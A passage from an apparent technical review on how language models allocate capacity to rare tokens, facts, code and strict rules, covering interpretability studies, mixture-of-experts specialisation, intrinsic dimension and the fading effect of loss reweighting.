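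A later paper by the same researchers, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), found a group of about 1 per cent of neurons for rare tokens and none for common ones. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, reports the same contrast in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, with 15 to 20 neurons above the power law. The studies define rarity differently. *Distributed Specialization* also leaves out the rarest tokens because their results were erratic, so it is unknown what these neurons do for them.

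Extra neurons for rare tokens are consistent with the prediction that rare concepts get less of a model's capacity, because these neurons raise or lower the probability of rare tokens as a class. Suppose that 5,000 tokens each appear once in 10 million. Together they appear once in 2,000, so a neuron that helps with all of them has 5,000 times the utility of one that helps with a single token. Tracking whether an unusual word is coming can therefore be useful even when a separate neuron for each unusual word would not be. A few dozen neurons shared among thousands of tokens still amount to far less than one neuron per token.

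Liu also tested whether the influential neurons form a separate module. The activity of neurons in a module should rise and fall together, and the module might receive its input through its own attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. In GPT-2 XL, the influential neurons clustered no more than random ones. Removing the most important attention head reduced their activity by about 8 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a random head and 45 per cent for all the heads in a layer. Information about rare tokens apparently reaches these neurons by the same routes as information about other tokens.

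The evidence on clustering is mixed, despite the title of *No Clustering, No Routing*. In *Distributed Specialization*, the influential neurons had a higher clustering score than random ones in all five models, for example 0.39 against 0.17 in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The first paper describes the neurons as a coordinated group, but in two of the five models it compared, the neurons that raised the probability of rare tokens were no more correlated with one another than random neurons were. The safest conclusion is that no one has found a separate module for rare tokens.

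All three studies also cover only the final layer, which determines the output words and is a poor place to look for concepts. They remove neurons one at a time, which can miss a mechanism that other neurons duplicate.

### How often a fact must appear to take a simple form

A fact links a subject to an object, as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" does. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated when a model handles a whole family of such facts by one simple rule. Their test uses the activation s for the subject at a middle layer and the activation o from which the model reads off the object at the end. Between the two lie many nonlinear layers. If the relation is linear, one matrix W and one vector b nonetheless give

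o ≈ Ws + b

for almost every musician. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how o responded to small changes in s. They then used the result in reverse to alter the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

They did this for 24 relations, including countries and their largest cities, companies and their chief executives, and stars and their constellations. They also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text. OLMo's training data are public, so they could count these appearances up to any point in training, over a total of about 2 trillion tokens.

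The average number of these joint appearances correlated more strongly with the causality score (r = 0.82) than did the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The two larger models had lower thresholds, as the capacity theories predict, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

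This evidence avoids the main problem with SAEs. The researchers named the relations in advance and used eight examples for each, so the tool got no more examples of frequent facts than of rare ones. But they didn't control the frequencies, and common relations differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, countries appear in many more kinds of text than stars, which appear mostly in astronomy.

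Relations passed the test at about the same number of appearances early and late in training. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that the interval between appearances matters more than the total. A pair seen 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens comes up about once every 41 million tokens, while one that takes 2 trillion tokens to reach 1,000 appearances comes up once every 2 billion. Model size may explain the conflict. In Gu and colleagues' runs, a model with 410 million parameters began to learn facts that appeared about once every 360 million tokens. Their threshold fell as models grew, and extrapolating that trend suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters could learn facts that appeared about once every 10 billion tokens. Both pairs would then be common enough to learn, and the total could matter more.

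Stars and constellations are the most informative exception. The average pair appeared together only about 21 times, yet the larger OLMo, given a few examples in its prompt, named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time. Its causality score was just 44 per cent. The model could recall the facts without the simple rule, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how. It might store them one by one, or use a rule too nonlinear for their test. A probe or an edit designed for linear representations would have underestimated how well the model could recall facts about a rare subject.

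Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training data from how linear its relation was. For relations the regression hadn't seen, the estimate fell within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 per cent of the time. The model's confidence in its answers was hardly any use for estimating frequency. Single estimates from linearity can still be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

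### The space given to words and categories

Another way to study allocation without an SAE is to look at tokens, because every model comes with a list of them and their frequencies can be counted. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) analysed 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each token, the study collected activations near the end of the model at every position where that token came next. The variance of these activations divides exactly into three parts: differences between categories of word, between words in the same category, and between contexts in which the same word comes next.

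In every model except GPT-2 XL, which has unusual geometry, context accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, the identity of the word within its category for 4 to 11 per cent and the category for 4 to 12 per cent. The shares, including the one that distinguishes categories, showed no consistent trend across a hundredfold range of model sizes.

In every model, the average activation for a frequent token lay closer to the overall centre of this space than that for a rare one, with correlations between frequency and distance of −0.25 to −0.38. The centre is an average weighted by frequency, so common tokens pull it towards themselves, and distance from it doesn't measure how much a word overlaps with others. The correlations therefore don't show that rare words get more room. Categories with more total occurrences also lay closer to the centre, but about 70 per cent of that correlation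 remained when Abrahao shuffled words among categories while preserving their frequencies. Most of the apparent effect of a category's frequency therefore comes from the individual words.

The number of different words in a category has a stronger influence on it, because of weight decay. A model scores each token by comparing the current activation with a vector for that token. If the vectors for all 1,000 words in a category share a component u, weight decay penalises u 1,000 times. In a category of 10 words, it penalises a component of the same length only 10 times.

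With two categories, only the difference between their shared components, Δ = u₁ − u₂, affects the predictions. Minimising 10|u₁|² + 1,000|u₂|² for a fixed Δ gives u₁ = 0.99Δ and u₂ = −0.01Δ, so the small category's shared component is 100 times as long as the large one's. In real models, the difference in length is in the predicted direction but far smaller. In the four models Abrahao checked, categories with more words had shorter shared components under every grouping tested, even after controlling for how often the categories occurred. Frequency had no consistent effect once the number of words was held fixed.

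This may put some rare words at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to their own frequency. Rare words tend to belong to large, open-ended categories such as nouns and names, where weight decay heavily penalizes a shared component. Abrahao did not train models without weight decay, so its role is inferred from the pattern.

The spread of words within a category depends on something else again, which is how much a model needs the context to choose between them. "A" and "an" are a pair for which the next word settles the matter, whereas a writer could often use either "big" or "large". Abrahao measures this as the information I that the context provides about the choice, and proves a lower bound for the case of two words. If q is the average probability of the first word, and the vectors for the two words differ by at most R, the activations must have a variance of at least

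16 q(1 − q) I / R²

The bound exists because the model converts activations to probabilities with a fixed pair of vectors, so a large change in probability requires a large change in activation. If "a" and "an" are equally common and the context fully determines which one appears, I is 0.69 (in natural units) and the minimum variance is 2.8/R². If the context only shifts the odds between "big" and "large" from 50:50 to 60:40 in favor of one or the other, the minimum is 0.08/R², about 34 times smaller.

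The bound held for all 286 pairs of words that Abrahao tested, usually by a wide margin. The bound applies to the total variance, but across whole categories, the spread between the average activations of different words followed the information in every model and under every grouping. This spread was largest in categories where the context nearly determines the right word, such as articles and other determiners. Word frequency did not explain the pattern, since a correlation of about 0.75 remained after Abrahao controlled for the category's frequency, its number of words and how evenly the model used them. One model's information scores also predicted the spread in a different model, which suggests that the pattern comes from the language rather than from a particular network.

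## Code, arithmetic and other strict domains compared with ordinary prose

English has a strict rule for choosing between "a" and "an" but leaves most other word choices flexible, whereas code follows strict rules almost everywhere. If strict rules lead a model to devote more machinery to a domain, the effect should be visible in code and arithmetic. Trained models contain many components that respond to code, but it is harder to show that strictness is the reason, because code is also common in training data and looks unlike ordinary prose.

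### What the code error latent responds to

Templeton and colleagues found the latent that responds to "rihgt" in the smallest of their three sparse autoencoders. Their test program is a Python function that takes two numbers, "left" and "right", and returns "left + rihgt". The latent activates almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also activates on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in the chat message.

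The latent detects more than misspelt names. It activates when a program divides by zero or tries to repeat a message −1 times. In ordinary training text, it activates on array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number, false assertions such as 1 == 2 and programs that exit with an error code. In all these cases a program has failed or is about to, though the cases share no spelling and little punctuation.

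To test whether the latent affects what Claude writes, the researchers steered it by fixing its activation at chosen values. With the activation at three times its usual maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program that adds 1 and 2. At minus five times the maximum, Claude ignored the misspelling in the faulty program and gave the correct program's output. With a small change to the end of the prompt, the same intervention made Claude rewrite the function without the mistake, though this result was sensitive to the prompt's wording.

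In these experiments, steering the latent changed whether Claude predicted an error message, which supports the idea that the latent exists because it helps to predict what comes next in a programming session. But the steering used values well beyond any that the latent reaches on ordinary text, so the results show what the direction can do more clearly than what it normally does. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that the model has many other features for different kinds of error.

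A single latent is not enough to show that a model devotes more machinery to code than to prose, especially since the researchers found this one by searching in code. They chose code because correctness is easy to define exactly there. A similar search for contradictions in novels might have found an equally impressive latent.

The same search produced a latent for addition. It activates on the name of a function that adds its inputs, even an uninformative name like "bar", and stays inactive if "bar" multiplies them. It also activates if "bar" calls another function that adds. When the researchers forced it to be active, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. Neither this latent nor the one for errors can simply be detecting how code looks.

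### Whether models represent correct code

A misspelt variable breaks the rules of the programming language, but a program can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list but checks the odd positions instead. The program runs without an error message, so the code error latent would have nothing obvious to detect.

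In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for latents related to this kind of correctness in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short Python problems with three tests each and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. A latent could therefore predict failure, perhaps by responding to a problem's difficulty, but it could not detect a mistake in the finished program.

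Tahimic and Cheng scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that fail) with recall (the share of failing programs that are flagged). The best latent for predicting failure scored 0.821, while the best for predicting success scored 0.504. They conclude that the model represents incorrect code as an anomaly but has no such representation of correct code.

The scores don't support that conclusion, because most of the programs were wrong. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, with 116 solved and 272 failed. Flagging all 388 as failures would give a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The failure latent's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 correspond to flagging 381 of them. On a measure that doesn't depend on how common failures are, both latents scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The model therefore has weak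 information about whether it will succeed, with no clear asymmetry between right and wrong.

Tahimic and Cheng steered with a different latent, one that was active more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. In the same test set, pushing the activations along its direction repaired 11 of the wrong programs (4.04 per cent) but broke 17 of the correct ones (14.66 per cent). It also shifted the model's attention towards the test cases in the prompt and away from the problem description.

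Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction made 83.6 per cent of the correct programs fail, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control direction. But the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction may be necessary for writing code of any kind, since it mainly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and comments.

Some of these directions also kept their effects in a version of Gemma 2 further trained to follow instructions, although the sparse autoencoders were trained only on the original model. The model evidently learned whatever these directions represent from ordinary text, and the later training preserved it.

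In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Ribeiro and colleagues compared the activations for correct and incorrect finished programs written for the same problems, and extracted a direction that separated them. They then used the direction to choose which of four candidate programs was correct, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. They repeated this for 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training examples, prompt wording and method of reading the activations.

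No combination was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use software libraries, one type of direction picked the right program 71 to 77 per cent of the time when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole program, but only 48 to 54 per cent when they used the last token. On HumanEval, a set of self-contained problems, the last token worked better. Directions learned from other collections of programs did worse on both benchmarks. With one artificial collection, average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing.

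The researchers suspected that the directions reflected irrelevant differences in style, so they made pairs of programs that differed by a single fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A direction learned from such pairs on BigCodeBench scored 83.3 per cent on new pairs of the same kind, but it picked the right program from the benchmark's own candidates only 19.6 per cent of the time. About a third of the shortfall came from reading the wrong layer. Rewriting the faulty programs with different names and structure, while keeping the fault, barely changed either score.

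These models therefore represent small faults in a form that a linear probe can detect, and the signal doesn't depend much on names or style. But telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is different from judging independent attempts at a task. The strict pass-or-fail final test has not led these fairly small models to form one dependable feature for whether a program passes.

### How many experts respond to code

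In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents on a layer's output, which is a weighted sum of the active experts' outputs. This let the researchers calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each latent.

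A latent was assigned to an expert if that expert supplied at least a fifth of its activation, averaged over a large body of text. In layer 30 of 48, 62 per cent of the latents had exactly one such expert. The language model GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 latents for each expert, named the expert's apparent role and sorted the 128 roles into eleven domains.

Computing received 28 experts, mathematics and reasoning 20, and "text form" 21. The text-form experts handle punctuation, document structure, delimiters and garbled characters. Art appeared in the label of only one expert, which also covered animals. Within computing, the labels were often specific. For the Java expert, 86.7 per cent of sampled latents had descriptions related to Java, compared with 1.9 per cent of latents drawn from the other experts. For an expert in arithmetic and polynomials, the figures were 59.1 and 6.7 per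 cent.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that these numbers follow the training data. They could not check, because Qwen3's developers have not published its data mixture. They cite the mixture for Llama 3, a different model, which was about 17 per cent code and 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning. If Qwen3's mixture was the same, its two strict domains made up about 42 per cent of the data, and they have 37.5 per cent of the experts. The categories don't match exactly, since the computing experts also cover subjects like cybersecurity, but the comparison gives no sign that strict domains get a larger share of the experts than of the data.

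Developers usually train these models with a penalty for sending too many tokens to a few experts, which favors spreading a domain with twice as many tokens over about twice as many experts. The number of experts for code is therefore better evidence of how much code the model processes than of how hard code is to represent.

### Whether experts specialise by domain or by syntax

Some earlier studies found experts that prefer whole domains, such as code, while others found that the choice of expert depends mainly on the token itself or on local syntax. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts perform narrower tasks. For example, one expert in the model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

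To measure specialisation, the researchers sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar tokens. They then compared the mixture of groups that each expert handles with the average for its layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the mixtures are identical and 1 when they have no groups in common. Suppose there are two groups, code and prose, and code makes up 10 per cent of a layer's tokens. An expert that receives half code and half prose scores 0.15, and one that receives only code scores 0.76.

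An expert that handled few tokens could get a high score by luck, so Herbst and colleagues also calculated the score of an imaginary expert that draws the same number of tokens at random. They applied the measure to the tokens that an expert receives and to the tokens whose probability it raises. In the late layers of OLMoE, the score for the tokens whose probability an expert raises was much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10, so they concluded that the experts there specialize in tasks rather than domains. The comparison does show narrow preferences, but it doesn't rule out broad ones, because a broad preference would also raise the score with 5,000 groups.

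Narrow experts also appear outside strict domains. Herbst and colleagues found one for the administrative geography of Iran and another for the rules of role-playing games. Both subjects have formulaic wording, but a sentence about an Iranian county is still usable if it contains a small mistake.

The same paper contains evidence for a prediction by Elhage and colleagues that each neuron in a mixture-of-experts model should be shared by fewer concepts. Herbst and colleagues trained probes for 58 concepts in code, LaTeX, parts of speech and ordinary text. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe limited to one neuron often did nearly as well as possible, whereas in ordinary models a probe usually needed more neurons. The comparison is biased towards mixture-of-experts models, because the researchers searched every expert for the best neuron and then tested it only on tokens sent to that expert.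 The advantage appeared in all four categories, so it probably comes from the architecture rather than the strictness of code.

Looking at individual neurons may explain why earlier studies disagreed about experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each type of text, they selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in a layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selections would share about 6 per cent.

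The neurons for a domain were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons specific to one domain, and the models sent more of that domain's tokens to these experts. Counting which experts process code will therefore show that some specialise in it, even though examining everything one of them does would show a mixture of domains.

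This result shows that code and prose use different neurons. It can't show whether code uses more, because Zhou and colleagues selected the same number of neurons for every domain.

### How a model represents an exact limit

Text written in ordinary words can also follow strict rules. In emails, court rulings and scanned documents, lines often have a maximum width, and a word that doesn't fit must go on the next line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The model receives a list of tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current one and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

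The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks correctly at every width. With a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten latents that respond to the number of characters since the last break. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and usually two are active at a time. The ranges grow wider as the count rises.

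The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variance. Replacing the position on this curve with the one for a different count changed whether Claude broke the line. Removing the dimensions the curve occupies greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on the loss for other tokens.

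A straight line would be a simpler way to represent counts, but it would need very large activations to keep neighbouring counts apart. If neighbours must be a distance d apart, 150 counts on a line starting at zero reach 150d, while the same counts fit around a circle with a radius of about 24d. In more than two dimensions the curve can also twist, so it fits into an even smaller space. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts best but take 150 dimensions.

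The curve also makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width, with a small offset. The match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width, near the end of the line. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. In the model's late layers, the space left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

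The model devotes a lot of machinery to one number. At least 11 attention heads in the first two layers help produce the character count, and further heads compare it with the width. Even so, the count is not exact, and probes trained after the second layer were typically wrong by about five characters.

Line breaking also helps to separate the effect of strictness from that of appearance, since the test text was prose with an everyday vocabulary. A model can evidently develop specialised machinery for a strict rule without the symbols and keywords that make code look distinctive. But the frequency of line breaking could also explain the machinery. Gurnee and colleagues call line breaking common in training data, and cite earlier work that found it among the 400 main groups of skills in a model with only 70 million parameters.

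Curved shapes also appear outside domains with strict rules. Gurnee and colleagues point to similar curves for colours, dates and years. Strictness may affect how finely a curve separates neighbouring values, but testing this would require comparing two equally common quantities that need different levels of precision in text.

### Why scientific prose has fewer dimensions

The character count curve occupies six dimensions, but a single number is enough to locate a point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent ways they can vary locally, so for this curve it is 1.

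You can estimate intrinsic dimension by counting a point's neighbours within a given distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling that distance roughly doubles the count. On a sheet, it multiplies the count by about 4, and in eight dimensions by about 256. This works even if the line or sheet is bent through a space with many more dimensions. Practical methods are more elaborate but use similar relations between distances and numbers of points.

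Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, applied such methods to the final-layer activations of each token in a text. Their main results come from Gemma 2 2B and a large collection of human-written and model-written texts.

| Type of text | Average intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Scientific and technical prose | 7.5 to 8 |
| News and encyclopaedia articles | 8 to 9 |
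| Opinion, informal explanations and fiction | 9 to 10.5 |

The order was nearly the same in two other models. This seems to conflict with Qwen3's many experts for mathematics and computing. If strict domains receive more machinery, we might expect careful scientific prose to vary in at least as many ways as a short story, but it varies in fewer.

A model can add detectors without adding dimensions. Ten latents cover the curve for character counts, and a model could use 20 narrower ones to describe the same curve more precisely without changing its intrinsic dimension. Strict rules could therefore lead to more detectors, because small differences matter, while also limiting the ways a text can vary.

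The measurements also cover different amounts of text. Pedashenko and colleagues measured how activations vary within a single document, while Zhuo and colleagues counted experts over 1.5 billion tokens. Activations might vary in eight ways within a geometry paper and in a different eight within a genetics paper, so a model could need many features for science as a whole even if each paper used only a few.

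The finding is also weaker evidence about strictness than it first appears. Strict rules leave fewer acceptable next tokens, which should make a model's predictions less uncertain. But once Pedashenko and colleagues accounted for text length, intrinsic dimension was essentially unrelated to this uncertainty. It was higher in texts with more varied words and lower in texts whose sentences repeated one another's words. Scrambling a text so that it lost its meaning but kept its pattern of repetition made little difference to its intrinsic dimension.

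Scientific papers repeat their technical terms, which may be enough to explain their low intrinsic dimension. Simplicity doesn't explain it, because texts rewritten for beginning learners of English averaged 9.5. Code is also repetitive, so it might have a low intrinsic dimension too, but the collection contained only prose, and scientific prose follows much looser rules than a program.

### Distinctive appearance as a rival explanation

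A model might have many components for code because brackets, operators and indentation help it predict what comes next, whether or not their rules are strict. A fair test of this explanation would use text that looks distinctive but has lenient rules.

A small series of forum posts from 2026 used existing sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-2 Small with the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 688 short texts in seven categories, including Python, mathematics, foreign languages, conversation and social media posts full of emoji. For each category, the series looked for latents that were strongly active on many texts in that category and few outside it.

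Python, mathematics and the emoji-laden posts all had more specialised latents than conversation or formal English. Strict rules could explain this for Python and mathematics, but not for the emoji-laden posts, where almost anything is acceptable. The latents also depended heavily on how a text was written. In GPT-2, the most specialised latent for sums written in symbols, such as "8-3", differed from the one for the same kind of sum in words. Across topics, different ways of writing the same content shared only about 15 per cent of their top latents in GPT-2 and 18 per cent in Gemma.

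The complete patterns of activity, however, were similar for texts on the same topic, even when the texts were written differently. In GPT-2, their average similarity was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. Researchers who look only at the few most active latents may therefore overestimate how much a model's representation depends on symbols and layout.

The study was too small to be conclusive. A language model wrote the short texts, the threshold for strong activity was arbitrary, and removing a specialised latent changed the output in only 7 of 44 tests on GPT-2 and 6 of 44 on Gemma. Still, the emoji result is a useful counterexample to the idea that a domain with specialised latents must be strict.

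Some evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Two of the text-form experts in Qwen3 specialise in garbled characters, which follow no rules. Zhou and colleagues found that even the format of a task affects which neurons matter. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing on the same kind of content shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60 per cent.

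Appearance can't explain everything, though. The code error latent responds to very different mistakes in three languages, and the addition latent depends on what a function does, whatever its name. The faults that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced were often a single character, and the directions for detecting them still worked when the style changed. Distinctive symbols plausibly account for many of the components that recognise a text as code, but the components that follow what the code does probably need another explanation, which could be strictness or the large amount of code in the training data.

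### A comparison that could separate the causes

None of these studies varied strictness while keeping frequency and appearance the same. Researchers could do this by training several small models on different versions of an invented language with three kinds of bracket. All versions would use the same tokens and layout. In the strictest version, the closing bracket would always match the opening one. In the others, it would match less often, and the two wrong kinds would be equally likely.

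Because strictness matters in theory only through the loss that a feature removes, the benefit of remembering the opening bracket is easy to calculate:

| How often the closing bracket matches | Bits saved each time | How many times as many brackets give the same total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 7.4 |
| 33% | 0 | none |

The researchers would train models on each version at several bracket frequencies. If only total benefit matters, a model trained on the 60 per cent version with 7.4 times as many brackets should devote about as much machinery to matching them as a model trained on the strictest version. A consistent difference within such pairs would be evidence that strictness has its own effect. Frequent brackets would also interfere with other features more often, so the researchers would need to compare the trend over many frequencies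 rather than rely on one pair.

Researchers could test the effect of appearance by replacing the brackets with ordinary words in half the runs. For example, "river" might open a passage that "lamp" has to close, with both words also appearing elsewhere in the text. If most of the machinery for code depends on distinctive symbols, much less of it should form in these runs.

Counting latents would be a poor way to compare the results, because a sparse autoencoder finds common features more easily than rare ones. The researchers know which bracket is open at every point, so they could search for that information directly in the model's activations. They could copy it from the activations on one text into those on another to see whether the predicted closing bracket changes, then count how many dimensions they have to copy and how many neurons they have to remove before the model stops matching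 brackets correctly.

A similar experiment could explain the code error latent. Suppose 2 per cent of the brackets in each of two sets of training texts are mismatched. In one set, an error message follows every mismatch. In the other, the same number of error messages appear at random places. Noticing a mismatch helps to predict what comes next only in the first set. If only the model trained on that set develops a general detector for mismatches, the detector forms because errors affect later text. If both models develop one, the detector may simply be responding to unlikely tokens.

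## Whether a higher penalty for errors changes what a model represents

In the experiments on rare facts and strict rules, every token counted equally in the loss. A developer who wants a model to be especially accurate about drug doses can instead multiply the loss on the dose tokens, show the model passages about doses more often, or reward correct doses in a later stage of training. The first two have the same effect in the utility formula, but a real network can respond to them differently, and sometimes neither ends up having an effect.

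### Weights, repetition and reward

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on chosen examples, and oversampling shows them more often. If a passage about doses normally comes up once in 1,000 training steps, tenfold weighting and tenfold oversampling give it the same average gradient per step, but weighting makes the gradient noisier. If the passage's unweighted gradient has size 1, the average squared gradient per step, which measures the noise, is 0.1 with weighting and 0.01 with oversampling.

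The larger steps produced by reweighting can also overshoot. If one normal step removes 30 per cent of an error, ten such steps leave about 3 per cent of it. A single step ten times as large moves three times the distance needed, leaving an error twice the original size in the opposite direction. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses stability arguments of this kind to explain why oversampling tends to work better than reweighting, and confirms the difference in experiments on regression, classification and learning from recorded decisions. Oversampling also gives a network less time to forget a rare example before seeing it again.

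Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model learns from its own answers. Training samples answers from the model, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty therefore has an effect only when the model makes the mistake during training. If the model gives a dangerous dose in one in 10,000 answers about doses, a run that samples 1,000 such answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of penalising the mistake, however large the penalty is.

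### Weights that stop mattering

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) provides the main evidence against a lasting effect of loss weights. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared.

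Very different weights also produced networks that classified individual images similarly. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This doesn't show that weights matter less than the starting point, because the 82 per cent figure is based on majority votes among nine networks, which vary less than single networks do.

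Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the predictions of the versions trained with the heaviest weighting took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes.

Weight decay preserved part of the effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales activations. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not preserve it. Mislabelling 5 per cent of the training images didn't bring the effect back either, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

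### Why the effect fades

Suppose that a classifier places every cat at −1 and every dog at +1 on a line. It has to choose a threshold b between them and a steepness s, which determines how confident it is at a given distance from the threshold. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual classification loss once the classifier is confident, and a weight of w on errors about dogs, the total loss is

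w e^(−s(1 − b)) + e^(−s(1 + b))

For a given steepness s, the best threshold is b = −ln(w)/(2s). If w is 256, that is −0.28 when s is 10 and −0.03 when s is 100. The threshold therefore starts well towards the cats, so that fewer dogs are mistaken for cats, and moves back towards the middle as the classifier gets steeper.

The classifier keeps growing more confident after it has separated the two groups, because more confidence lowers the loss on every image. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that a linear classifier trained on separable data ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups, however the examples are weighted. The difference between the classifier's boundary and this final one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, which helps to explain why Byrd and Lipton had to train for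 so long to see the effect of the weighting fade.

Weight decay limits the steepness, s. If s stops growing at 10, the threshold stays at −0.28, and if s stops at 3, the threshold stays at −0.92. The same loss weight can therefore have a small or large effect depending on the amount of weight decay, which developers usually choose for other reasons. This is why Byrd and Lipton object to relying on loss weights.

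Xu and colleagues also analyse data that a linear classifier can't fully separate. The loss weights do affect the final solution in this case, because the classifier has to make some errors and the weights determine which ones matter most.

### Replies and remedies

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the loss function causes the problem. The usual loss falls exponentially with confidence, so a weight of 256 shifts confidence by a fixed amount, which matters less as confidence grows. If the loss instead falls as 1/z, where z is the confidence in the right answer, the best threshold in the cats and dogs example stays at −0.88 however steep the classifier becomes. In their experiments on images, weighting a loss of this type gave test accuracy up to 9 per cent higher than weighting the usual loss.

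*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) keeps the exponential loss but multiplies the classifier's confidence by a different factor for each class. If the factor for dogs is one third, the classifier has to leave three times as much room between the threshold and the dogs as on the other side, so the threshold settles at −0.5.

Changing the tail of the loss may not be enough in general. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for squared error, which has no exponential tail. The proof covers weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. In a linear model, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent and there are more parameters than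 examples, such updates can reach only one solution that fits all the data, so every choice of weights leads to it. Three weighting methods produced the same model when trained on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. The paper also shows that regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

They extend the proof to extremely wide networks, but these behave almost like linear models, with features that hardly change during training. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a higher penalty would lead a network to build different features. Byrd and Lipton looked at which labels a network assigned, not at its features, and two networks can assign the same labels while representing cats and dogs differently.

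The effect of oversampling fades for the same reason as that of weighting. Wang and colleagues point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and copies don't move the widest gap between classes. But removing images from one class did change the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks, and loss weights didn't undo the change. In ordinary text, a common concept appears in many different passages, and a model can learn more from these than from repeated copies of one passage. Raising the penalty for errors about a rare concept therefore can't fully replace more varied examples of it.

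### When rare classes merge

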